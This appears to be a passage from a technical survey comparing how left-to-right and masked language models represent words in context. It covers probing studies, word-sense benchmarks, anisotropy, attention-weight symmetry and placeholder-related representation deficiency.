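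The left-to-right model was the first GPT. Probes on its vectors scored at chance for words that had not yet appeared, so they could recover nothing about "questioned" or "judge" from the vector at "lawyer". Once the subject had appeared, the probes recovered its number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from the later words, with only a slight decline over distance. The vectors of a 12-layer BERT carried the number and animacy of both nouns throughout the sentence. These results roughly match the third view's prediction that left-to-right vectors make good use of earlier words and lack only the later ones.

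But one result doesn't fit that view. GPT's vector at "judge" held less information about the judge than about the lawyer several words earlier, although the model had access to both words. Klafka and Ettinger suggest that left-to-right models may give priority to earlier information, but they did not test this.

BERT's vectors were selective too. The subject's gender could be recovered almost perfectly from the subject's own vector, but with only about 75% accuracy from the vector of any other word. ELMo, which joins its two directions late, kept the subject's gender available at all the later words and did about as well as BERT overall. ELMo's overall result is only weak evidence against deep mixing, because each question concerns a single word and none requires combining a left cue with a right cue, as the example about whether the plan worked does.

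To test the effect of distance, Klafka and Ettinger inserted phrases between the subject, verb and object, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The patterns stayed much the same, except that ELMo's vector at the object lost some information about the subject. They also trained probes to identify the exact neighbouring word from 30 candidates. Accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%. It stayed fairly steady across the sentence for BERT but dropped quickly with distance for ELMo.

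Larger left-to-right models have the same gap. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* repeats the test with Llama models of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, and the probes again have great difficulty with the vectors of words that come before the one in question.

In natural text, a left-to-right vector can contain a guess about what comes next. Arthanari, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Contextual Representations for Dependency Relations*, tested this with a small LSTM that they had trained to detect grammatical links between words. A probe on its forward vectors predicted the next word's part of speech correctly 37% of the time, compared with 17% for always choosing the most common one. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point three words ahead and was gone at five. Such guesses can therefore make up for very little of the context to the right that the vector lacks.

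### Telling word senses apart

Most users care more about whether the vector for "bank" reflects the right kind of bank than about whether it shows that a neighbouring word is singular. The standard test is Word-in-Context (WiC), which Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) built from dictionary examples. Each item has two sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bed" has different meanings in "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" and "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep". A static vector doesn't help because it is the same in both sentences.

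Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados took the frozen vectors of the word in the two sentences and answered "same meaning" if their cosine similarity was above a threshold. They set the threshold on separate examples. Accuracy on the 1,400 test items was as follows:

| Vectors compared | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Static vector of the word | 50 (chance) |
| ELMo, first layer | 57.7 |
| word2vec, average of all words in the sentence | 58.7 |
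| context2vec | 59.3 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 65.4 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 65.5 |
| Human judges | 80.0 |

BERT was clearly the best model, but ELMo did no better than comparing averaged word2vec vectors, a method that ignores word order and does not single out the target word. This gives some support for combining left and right context in every layer, though BERT also differs from ELMo in architecture, size and training text. Even BERT was only 15 points above chance. Fine-tuning may not add much, since the RoBERTa model that Ravishankar and colleagues trained on normal text scored 67.4% on WiC.

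The position of the cue should matter a lot for left-to-right models. One WiC item compares "Justify the margins" with "The end justifies the means". In the first sentence, all the context comes after "Justify", so a left-to-right model would give the word the same vector in any sentence that begins with it. In other items, the cue comes first. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tested no purely left-to-right model and gave only one overall score for each system, so their results cannot show how much cue position matters.

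Other tests ask whether the occurrences of a word form groups by meaning. The method in *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) assigns each occurrence to the nearest of several stored sense vectors, and solves a WiC item by checking whether both occurrences get the same sense. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, avoid sense labels. They collect a word such as "current" from Wikipedia articles on physics, economics and geography, and treat the subject area as a stand-in for the meaning. For each occurrence, let $a$ be its average distance to the others from the same area and $b$ its average distance to those from one other area. The silhouette score is

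$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A score near zero means that the two groups overlap. The cue comes before "current" in "electric current" and after it in "current account", so a left-to-right model should do worse on the second phrase unless earlier text has already made the subject clear.

Clean groups are hard to find without labels. Marques and colleagues cite work by Mosolova and colleagues (2025), in which no unsupervised clustering method did better than simply putting all of a word's occurrences into one group. The separation between senses also varies by layer. In the left-to-right models that *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) examines, the two senses of a word are furthest apart in the middle layers and move closer together again by the last.

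Direct comparisons between left-to-right and masked models give conflicting results. Qorib, Moon and Ng (2024), in *Are Decoder-Only Language Models Better than Encoder-Only Language Models*, found that large left-to-right models captured word meaning less well than a far smaller encoder. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, unmodified Llama models matched BERT at predicting how concrete people find a word in a given sentence, and how strongly they associate it with senses such as sight or hearing. They also matched BERT at identifying whether a verb describes an action with an endpoint, but were worse than the 12-layer BERT at identifying whether it describes something that lasts. One possible reason for the conflicting results is that a word's concreteness depends largely on the word itself, so missing the later context makes little difference.

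### What left-to-right models can say about a word's meaning

Recent work usually puts the question to the model in a prompt instead of comparing vectors. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, gave open left-to-right models pairs of sentences and asked whether a word meant the same in both. One set had 20 words with broadly different meanings. The other had 924 words and the finer distinctions of a dictionary. In some runs, the prompt also listed the possible meanings. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the models answered without first explaining their reasoning:

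| Model | Broad meanings | Broad, meanings listed | Fine meanings | Fine, meanings listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B | 58.0 | 63.1 | 59.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 65.9 | 75.3 | 59.1 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 85.5 | 93.9 | 75.1 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 86.3 | 94.1 | 73.5 | 77.6 |

GPT-3 scored close to chance on prompted WiC in 2020, so this is a large improvement. Listing the meanings helped every model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lies in knowing how finely to divide meanings. Their human evaluation supports this, since in many apparent errors the model had drawn a finer distinction than the annotators, for example between a social club and a club's governing body. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025), models explained a word's meaning in their own words with up to 98% accuracy.

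These scores can't be compared with the 65.5% for BERT's frozen vectors, because a prompted model answers after reading both sentences and can use every cue on either side of the word. The results show that left-to-right training can teach a model to distinguish word senses very well, but not that the vector at the word itself contains the right sense. In "Justify the margins", a left-to-right model's vector for "Justify" can't contain the right sense because it can't use the words that follow.

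Poor vectors earlier in the text can still reduce a model's accuracy even when it reads everything before answering. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compares multiple-choice prompts that put the answer options before the passage with prompts that put them after it. When the options come first, their vectors can't reflect the passage, even though the final position has access to both. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by an average of 8.2%. The test measures reading comprehension rather than word senses, but the limitation is the same.

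### Static vectors distilled from BERT

One token vector for "bank" could be better than another because it captures more from the sentence, or because it better represents what "bank" means in general. To separate these possibilities, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie turned token vectors into static ones in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (2020). They ran a model on many sentences containing a word and averaged the word's vectors. This gives one vector per word, as in word2vec, so the vector doesn't change with the sentence.

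They tested the vectors on word similarity. People rate how similar two words are, and the score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarities of the vectors, with 1 for perfect agreement. The last three rows of the table use 100,000 sentences and the best layer for each test:

| Source of the static vectors | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex999 | SimVerb3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
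| word2vec | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| GloVe | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| XLNet, 24 layers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

BERT's averaged vectors beat word2vec on all four tests. Picking the best layer for each test gives BERT an unfair advantage, but with 500,000 sentences, the sixth layer alone also beat word2vec on all four. So BERT has learned more than word2vec about words in general, in addition to adapting them to a sentence. Its averaged vectors do better even though a single static vector captures, on average, less than 5% of the variation in a word's token vectors, according to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019).

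The table seems to show that left-to-right training teaches less about words, since GPT-2 is no better than word2vec overall. Gupta and Jaggi (2021), in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, found otherwise with more text and a better method. They kept CBOW's objective and replaced its average of static vectors with an average of the token vectors that a trained network computes for the sentence. With $M(S,x)$ as the network's vector for word $x$ in sentence $S$, the method learns static vectors $u$ by minimising

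$$\sum_{S}\sum_{w\in S}\Big[\ell(u_w\cdot E_S) + \sum_{w'}\ell(-u_{w'}\cdot E_S)\Big], \qquad E_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} M(S,x),$$

where $\ell(x)=\log(1+e^{-x})$ and the inner sum runs over random words, as in negative sampling. The target word stays in the sentence, so $E_S$ can contain traces of it. Hiding it would have required a separate pass through the network for every word.

This is close to a direct test of the second view, because it upgrades one part of CBOW and leaves the rest in place. Gupta and Jaggi trained all the vectors below on the same Wikipedia text. Similarity is the average over five tests and accuracy the average over six classification tasks, such as judging film reviews. The networks had 12 layers and read whole paragraphs:

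| Source of the static vectors | Word similarity | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 0.48 | 74.6 |
| Skip-gram | 0.54 | 76.8 |
| CBOW with the whole sentence as context | 0.56 | 75.3 |
| BERT | 0.60 | 79.9 |
| RoBERTa | 0.63 | 79.4 |
| GPT-2 | 0.62 | 79.4 |

Replacing CBOW's window with the whole sentence raised the similarity score more than replacing averaged static vectors with BERT's token vectors did. GPT-2 matched BERT, and even with simple averaging on the full Wikipedia text, both scored about 0.54. This is probably because the average covers so many sentences that it matters little if each GPT-2 vector reflects only the words before it. The comparison with word2vec still gives BERT and GPT-2 an advantage, because they had learned from other text before they processed Wikipedia.

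The classification results are less informative about the value of using the sentence at hand. Static vectors from BERT scored 3.1 points higher than skip-gram's, and fine-tuned BERT scored another 5.8 points higher, at 85.7%. GPT-2 scored 85.1%, which is 5.7 points above its own static vectors. But much of the gain over static vectors may come from fine-tuning. Gupta and Jaggi also tested frozen versions of BERT and RoBERTa that had previously been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The BERT version scored 79.1%, slightly below the static vectors from ordinary BERT, and the RoBERTa version scored 82.1%, 2.7 points above those from ordinary RoBERTa. This comparison is also uneven, because the frozen networks got only a linear classifier, while the static vectors got a small network that could combine neighbouring words.

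More recent left-to-right models also represent words well without context. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) found that these models grouped related words more tightly than older models and did better on analogies.

### BERT and the word "not"

A model does not necessarily use the context it has. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) adapts tests from research on how people predict words and puts the blank at the end of every sentence. All the useful context is on the left, so BERT's access to both sides makes no difference.

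In the best-known test, BERT completes sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". For 18 nouns, Ettinger compared the probabilities of a matching category (here, "bird") and a wrong one ("tree"). Both sizes of BERT assigned a higher probability to the true completion for every noun when the sentence lacked "not", but for none when it included "not". For "A robin is not a ___", the larger model's top two predictions were "robin" and "bird".

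BERT did better with statements that people would naturally make, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". The smaller model preferred the true completion in 87.5% of the natural negative sentences, and the larger model did so in all of them. Both models again scored zero on less natural negative sentences. Ettinger thinks the difference probably comes from how often such statements occur in the training text, not from an understanding of negation. The natural test had only a handful of sentences of each kind.

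Training does little to teach BERT what "not" implies. Many words can truthfully follow "A robin is not a", so the negation barely narrows down the answer, while "robin" is a strong cue for "bird". Deep mixing lets a network with attention compute that "false" and "failed" together mean success, but the network will learn to do so only if this improves its predictions often enough.

Ettinger's other tests show that BERT uses more than associations between words. One compared the probability it gave a word in two contexts, such as "served" after "which customer the waitress had" and after "which waitress the customer had". The larger model gave the word a higher probability in the sensible context in 86% of cases, but by more than one percentage point in only 43%. On a set of two-sentence stories, its top prediction was correct 35% of the time. Shuffling the words of the first sentence cut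 this to 17%, so BERT was using their order.

Both BERT models date from 2018, and today's large language models can generally handle sentences as simple as these. That improvement is weak evidence about masking, because the newer models are much larger and most have also been trained to follow instructions.

### When the probe does the learning

Ettinger took the answers from BERT's own predictions. Klafka and Ettinger trained a separate network, called a probe, to extract them, and a probe can learn part of the task by itself. If the vector at "questioned" contains enough information to identify "lawyer", a large probe could memorise from its training examples that lawyers are animate. It would then answer correctly even if the vector did not encode animacy directly. Sinha and colleagues' grammar probe illustrates the problem, because it did almost as well on a model trained on random words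 as on the normal one.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "lawyer" might always get label 1 and "judge" label 0. The same kind of probe then has to predict these labels from the same vectors. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. A score of 95% on animacy is weak evidence that the vectors represent animacy if the probe also scores 90% on random labels, but much stronger evidence if it scores only 60% on them.

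Klafka and Ettinger's GloVe check shows that the information came from context, but not how much the probe contributed. They did find similar results with smaller and larger probes, and exact words were harder to recover than general properties. If the probes had worked only by identifying the neighbour and looking up its properties, the properties should have been no easier to recover. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* includes a control with random labels and another in which the models see the words without their sentences. Bommasani and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging vectors, which involves no training.

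A control task can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the output changes. *Lost in the Prompt Order* does this for multiple-choice questions. When the options came after the passage, blocking their attention to the passage reduced accuracy by an average of 26.8%. When the options came first, replacing their vectors with ones computed after the passage raised accuracy by 6.0%. The model's answer therefore depends on what the options' vectors contain, and some of its errors occur because those vectors lack context from the passage.

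## Differences in geometry, layers and attention weights

A probe tests for one property at a time. Researchers have also compared models more broadly, by how their vectors change from layer to layer, which directions those vectors point in, and their attention weights. Many of these comparisons find a difference without showing that it affects performance on any task. The clearest exception is that masked models set aside part of each vector for the placeholder. Task scores rise when the models no longer have to do this.

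### From the current word to the next one

In "The bank was steep and muddy", a left-to-right model has to turn the stored vector for "bank" into a vector that predicts "was", while a masked model has to end with a vector that predicts the word at the same position. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, traced how the vectors change from layer to layer. They trained one six-layer transformer from left to right, one with BERT's masking recipe, and one to translate English into German. All three had the same data, architecture and starting weights. The main results come from 5.8 million sentences, but the patterns also held for other amounts of data and other starting weights.

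To measure how much a vector reveals about a word, they collected the vectors of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. At each layer, they sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters and computed the mutual information between cluster $c$ and token $w$:

$$I = \sum_{c,w} p(c,w)\,\log\frac{p(c,w)}{p(c)\,p(w)}$$

This is the PMI from the analysis of word2vec, averaged over all pairs. It is highest when every cluster contains only one word, and zero when every cluster contains the same mixture of words.

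In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. In the masked model, information about the current token also fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the first phase context encoding and the second token reconstruction.

A single position can recover information it has lost because its neighbours have absorbed some of it in the meantime. Each layer receives only the output of the layer below, so information can't be recovered once all positions have lost it. The same indirect path through neighbours is why a deep two-sided network can't usefully be trained to predict unmasked words.

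During training, BERT sees some of the tokens it has to predict replaced with random ones and others left unchanged, which encourages it to reconstruct the original word. When Voita and colleagues looked only at the random replacements, information about the wrong input word decreased across the layers, while information about the correct word increased.

The translation model helps separate the effect of the objective from that of two-sided context. Its encoder also has bidirectional attention, but it isn't trained to predict the word at each position. It lost some information about the current word, though much less than the left-to-right model, and never regained it, so the masked model's rebuilding of this information comes from its prediction task. Overall, the masked and translation vectors were still more similar to each other than to the left-to-right vectors, and changing the objective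 affected the vectors much more than changing the random starting weights.

A second test, which did not use clusters, gave the same result. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of ten similar words (for "is", these might include "are" and "was"). They counted how many of a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. They also used nearest neighbours to track the influence of context across layers. In the left-to-right model, the previous word's identity mattered less in higher layers, and the next word's mattered more. In the masked model, the words on either side mattered most at the second layer.

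In these left-to-right models, the top-layer vector at "bank" had lost much of the information about "bank" and the words before it. This is evidence against the view that left-to-right models lack only access to later words. Voita and colleagues suggest that this loss is why masked training works better for pretraining, but they didn't test their models on any tasks. The loss at the top also doesn't show that the model never computed the information. Left-to-right models separate the senses of ambiguous words best in a middle layer, and a user can take vectors from there instead.

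The corrupted input used in masked training is enough to explain one other difference between the models, which has little to do with the direction of context. Voita and colleagues measured a word's influence by preventing other words from attending to it at one layer and checking how much those words' vectors changed. Rare words had an extreme influence at every layer of the left-to-right model, but not in the lower layers of the masked one. When they retrained the left-to-right model with 10% of its input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared.

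### How much a word's vector varies

If a model adapts "bank" to each sentence, its vectors for the word should differ. Ethayarajh, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this with self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences. For a word that has the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ at some layer,

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\ne j}\cos(v_j, v_k).$$

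A static vector has a self-similarity of 1. Lower values mean that the vector depends more on context, but they must be compared with the similarity between vectors of unrelated words. If unrelated words have an average similarity of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's vectors in different contexts are less similar to each other than the vectors of unrelated words are. The tendency of all vectors to point in similar directions is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh measured it as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words and subtracted it from the self-similarity.

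The comparison covered ELMo, the 12-layer BERT and the 12-layer GPT-2. In all three, adjusted self-similarity was lower in higher layers, and GPT-2 had the lowest. Anisotropy mostly increased from lower to higher layers. In GPT-2, the average similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

Ethayarajh describes GPT-2's last layer as almost maximally context-specific, but subtracting the average similarity between random words makes this result unavoidable. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so when random words score almost 1, the adjusted score has to be close to zero or negative. The lower layers leave more room for a real difference between the models.

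Low self-similarity also doesn't show that a model separates meanings. "The", "of" and "to" were among the words with the lowest scores, and they have few distinct senses but occur in very many contexts. A left-to-right model also uses the vector at "the" to predict the next word, which could be almost any noun or adjective. Some of the variation in GPT-2's vectors may therefore reflect the next word rather than the current word's meaning.

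The three models differed in how similar their vectors were for words in the same sentence. In ELMo, the vectors became more alike in higher layers. In BERT, they became less alike but stayed more similar than those of random words. In GPT-2, they were no more alike than those of random words in most layers. Ethayarajh leaves the cause open. BERT's two-sided context, which every word in a sentence shares, may not explain the similarity, because ELMo showed the strongest similarity of all and it joins two one-directional models.

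Ethayarajh's figure of less than 5% for the variation in a word's token vectors that a static vector explains holds for every layer of all three models. The measure is the share of variation along the single best direction,

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the table of a word's vectors, minus the same share for random words. This seems to conflict with the good results that Bommasani and colleagues got from averaged BERT vectors.

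The two findings may be compatible because of how the share was computed. For vectors of equal length, the share can't be smaller than their average cosine similarity, because the direction of their mean alone accounts for that much. Yet GPT-2's share before the adjustment was only about 30%, in layers where even unrelated words had an average similarity of 0.6. The calculation most likely subtracted the word's average vector first, as principal component analysis normally does. If so, the 5% describes how a word's vectors vary around their average, not how useful that average is as a static vector.

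Ethayarajh also used the best direction for each word as a static vector. On the SimLex999 word similarity test, vectors from BERT's first layer scored 0.315, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.174 for GPT-2's first layer. Gupta and Jaggi instead trained static vectors on each network's output, and found that GPT-2's were about as good as BERT's. GPT-2's low score on SimLex999 is therefore probably due more to the extraction method than to a lack of information about words in GPT-2.

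### Why unrelated words look alike

A single number in each vector can produce high cosine similarity between random words, even though such similarity suggests that a model squeezes its vectors into a narrow cone. Suppose each vector has 768 numbers, of which 767 are unrelated between words and have a typical size of 1, while the last is always 30. The dot product of two such vectors is about $30^2 = 900$, and the squared length of each is about $767 + 900 = 1{,}667$, so their cosine similarity is about 0.54. Without the last number it would be about 0, even though the other 767 numbers, which distinguish the words, are unchanged.

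*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) shows that a few dimensions, which it calls rogue dimensions, dominate similarity measures in real models. They respond strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of both GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average similarity between two tokens in first position was above 0.99. For tokens elsewhere, it was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. GPT-2 is a left-to-right model and RoBERTa a masked one, so the training objective seems to make little difference to how anisotropic they are.

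More recent work also points to causes that both kinds of model share. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found anisotropy in language models whose objectives should not directly cause it, and in transformers trained on data other than text. They conclude that it is inherent to transformers. But attention can't be the only cause. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.9999 (an angle of roughly 0.8 degrees) for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that carries a running state through the text and has no attention. It cites about 0.99 (roughly 8 degrees) for averaged BERT vectors.

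Giving a left-to-right model access to later words doesn't remove the effect either. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* found that anisotropy still rose through Llama's layers after the causal mask was removed, with or without contrastive training, although its initial hypothesis was that bidirectional attention might reduce anisotropy.

The training algorithm may contribute as well. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) analyses how the output vectors of a language model move during training. When the model predicts from a final vector $h$ and the correct token is $t$, the gradient for the output vector of token $i$ is

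$$g_i = -(\delta_{it} - p_i)\,h,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Summed over the vocabulary, these gradients cancel, because the probabilities add up to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average output vector where it is. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales the update of each number separately, so the updates no longer have to cancel and all the vectors can shift together. The same calculation applies to masked and left-to-right models, since both predict tokens with a softmax.

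Static vectors, including skip-gram vectors, can also be anisotropic. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured the stored token vectors of six recent large language models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model. Because individual models can differ this much, a comparison of one masked model with one left-to-right model is weak evidence about the effects of their training objectives.

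Anisotropy may not be a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that the grammar of natural language may favour vectors that use few directions, and reports supporting measurements from encoder-style and decoder-style models. It also cites findings that vectors spread evenly in all directions can be incompatible with clear clusters. Correcting for anisotropy has improved some sentence vectors, but the best amount of evenness may depend on the task, according to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025).

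### Symmetric and directional attention weights

Masked and left-to-right training leave clearer traces in the weights that control attention. If $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys, only their combination affects the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$:

$$q_i\cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W x_j, \qquad W = W_q W_k^{\top},$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors that enter the layer. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, asked what each objective does to $W$.

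The derivative of $x_i^{\top}Wx_j$ with respect to $W$ is the outer product $x_i x_j^{\top}$, a table of every number in $x_i$ times every number in $x_j$. It is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. When token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, training therefore adds a multiple of this matrix to $W$. The whole update is roughly

$$\Delta W \propto \sum_i\sum_{j\in C_i}\beta_{ij}\,x_i x_j^{\top}.$$

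Here $C_i$ is the set of context tokens for target $i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ depends on how attending more to $j$ would have changed the prediction.

Take the phrase "river bank" and give the two words very short vectors, $x_{\text{river}} = (1,0)^{\top}$ and $x_{\text{bank}} = (1,1)^{\top}$, with every $\beta$ equal to 1. In left-to-right training, "river" helps to predict "bank" but never the reverse, so the update is

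$$x_{\text{bank}}\,x_{\text{river}}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

One column has length 1.41 and the other has length 0, while both rows have length 1. If each word also helps to predict the other, training adds the reverse product as well:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is symmetric, meaning it stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. With a symmetric $W$, the score before the softmax is the same from "bank" to "river" as from "river" to "bank".

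The result requires $\beta_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ji}$ to be about equal, so each word must help predict the other to about the same degree. Wibisono and Wang needed a similar assumption to derive word analogies, and it is just as debatable here.

The theorem about large columns also depends on the language. If "bank" had come before "river" in the example, the update would have had one large row instead of one large column. Every pair has one context token and one target, so the two roles occur equally often over a whole text. Saponati and colleagues therefore have to assume that most words in the vocabulary serve as context more often than as targets, which happens if those words tend to occur early in a text. If words were equally likely at every position, the imbalance would disappear.

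Masked training also departs from the ideal case because a model predicts only the hidden tokens, so two tokens predict each other only if both are hidden. Saponati and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the updates are symmetric at usual masking rates. When both tokens are hidden, the first layer usually receives two placeholders instead of the actual words. The paper's derivation leaves out another source of symmetry. Visible words in an encoder's lower layers also attend to each other in both directions, and training adjusts those attention scores because they affect the final prediction.

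### Attention weights in trained models

To test the theory, Saponati and colleagues split $W$ into a symmetric part $S = \tfrac12(W+W^{\top})$ and an antisymmetric part $N = \tfrac12(W-W^{\top})$. They compared the parts with a symmetry score, which is in essence

$$s = \frac{\lVert S\rVert^2 - \lVert N\rVert^2}{\lVert W\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0 for a large random one. The published formula has an extra factor of 2, which doesn't fit its stated range of −1 to 1, so comparisons between models are safer than the absolute values. A second score compares unusually long rows with unusually long columns, and is negative if the columns dominate. The table gives the median over each model's layers:

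| Model | Training | Symmetry | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | masked | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | masked | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | masked | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| BERT-tiny, 2 layers | masked | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| GPT-2 | left-to-right | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | left-to-right | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | left-to-right | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | left-to-right | 0.00 | −0.58 |

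The older masked models are much more symmetric than any left-to-right model, as the theory predicts. ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, is barely more symmetric than LLaMA-2-13B, and DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, scores slightly higher, at 0.19. The second score separates masked from left-to-right models less well, since the most column-dominated model is BERT-tiny, a masked model. These models differ in more than their objective, but Saponati and colleagues also trained 12-layer networks with each objective on the same data. Symmetry grew during masked training and stayed low during left-to-right training.

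BehnamGhader and colleagues guessed that Mistral-7B still works without its causal mask because its developers had used some bidirectional attention in pretraining. That should have left some symmetry, but Mistral's symmetry score is 0.00, lower than that of LLaMA-2-7B, which performs badly without its mask. This is only weak evidence against their guess, because Mistral also shares keys between attention heads, which may lower the score by itself.

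Saponati and colleagues then gave encoders symmetric weights from the start by setting $W_k = W_q$. In the table, time saved is how much sooner training reached the final loss of the ordinary version:

| Layers and training text | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, Jigsaw (online comments) | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
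| 4, Red Pajama (web text) | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12, Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12, Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The gain was much smaller with 12 layers than with 4, and on one dataset it vanished. Besides making the start symmetric, setting $W_k = W_q$ makes a token's initial score for itself the squared length of its own query, which can't be negative, and tends to give high scores to tokens with similar vectors. The gain may come from starting with attention to similar words. Saponati and colleagues report only how well the models predict hidden words, so it remains unknown whether a symmetric start produces better vectors for other tasks.

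### Dimensions reserved for the placeholder

Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) found in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* that a model trained with placeholders uses some dimensions of its vectors only for them, and these dimensions are wasted when the placeholders are absent after training. For example, if each vector had three numbers and the third was nonzero only at a placeholder, every word in intact text would have only two useful numbers.

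Real vectors don't divide so neatly, so Meng and colleagues used a measure called effective rank. With singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ for a table of $d$-number vectors, it is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2} \ge 0.9.$$

An effective rank of 10 means that ten directions account for 90% of the variation. The 12-layer RoBERTa processed 5 million tokens of text twice, once with 15% of the tokens hidden and once intact. The effective rank was lower for the intact text at almost every layer, and the gap widened towards the top layers. The gap was also clear in a model trained with BERT's mixed recipe, so the recipe doesn't solve the problem.

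The reason is that placeholders all start from one stored vector and differ only in position, but by the top layer their vectors must point in many directions to predict thousands of different words. Meng and colleagues prove that the vectors of real words can't span all the directions the placeholders use. If they did, repeated attention would collapse all the vectors towards a single direction, and the placeholders could not make such varied predictions.

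The proof leaves out residual connections and the small networks between attention layers, both of which can counteract such a collapse. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem. But a lower effective rank doesn't by itself show that a model performs worse on any task.

The proposed fix, MAE-LM, tests this by removing the hidden tokens from the main network's input. For "The bank was ___ and muddy", the network receives only "The", "bank", "was", "and" and "muddy", each with its original position. A smaller, four-layer network then takes the resulting vectors, adds a placeholder at the fourth position and predicts "steep". After pretraining, only the main network is kept. Pretraining takes about as long as usual because the main network processes fewer tokens, which offsets the smaller network's added work.

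With the same data and training settings, MAE-LM raised the average GLUE score from 85.2 to 86.1. On SQuAD 2.0, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 78.3% to 81.1%. Within GLUE, the score rose by 3.6 points on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, but fell by 1.2 on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical. A 24-layer version trained on half as much data as RoBERTa averaged 89.3 on GLUE, compared with RoBERTa's 88.9.

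Several variants help to show where the gain comes from:

| Version | GLUE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary masked training | 85.2 |
| Ordinary masked training with the extra four layers | 85.1 |
| Random words in place of placeholders | 85.1 |
| Placeholders in the main network, reset before the extra layers | 85.9 |
| Placeholders only in the extra layers (MAE-LM) | 86.1 |

The extra layers alone do not help. With random words, the model has no placeholders to reserve dimensions for, but the random words also damage the context, and the two effects seem to cancel out.

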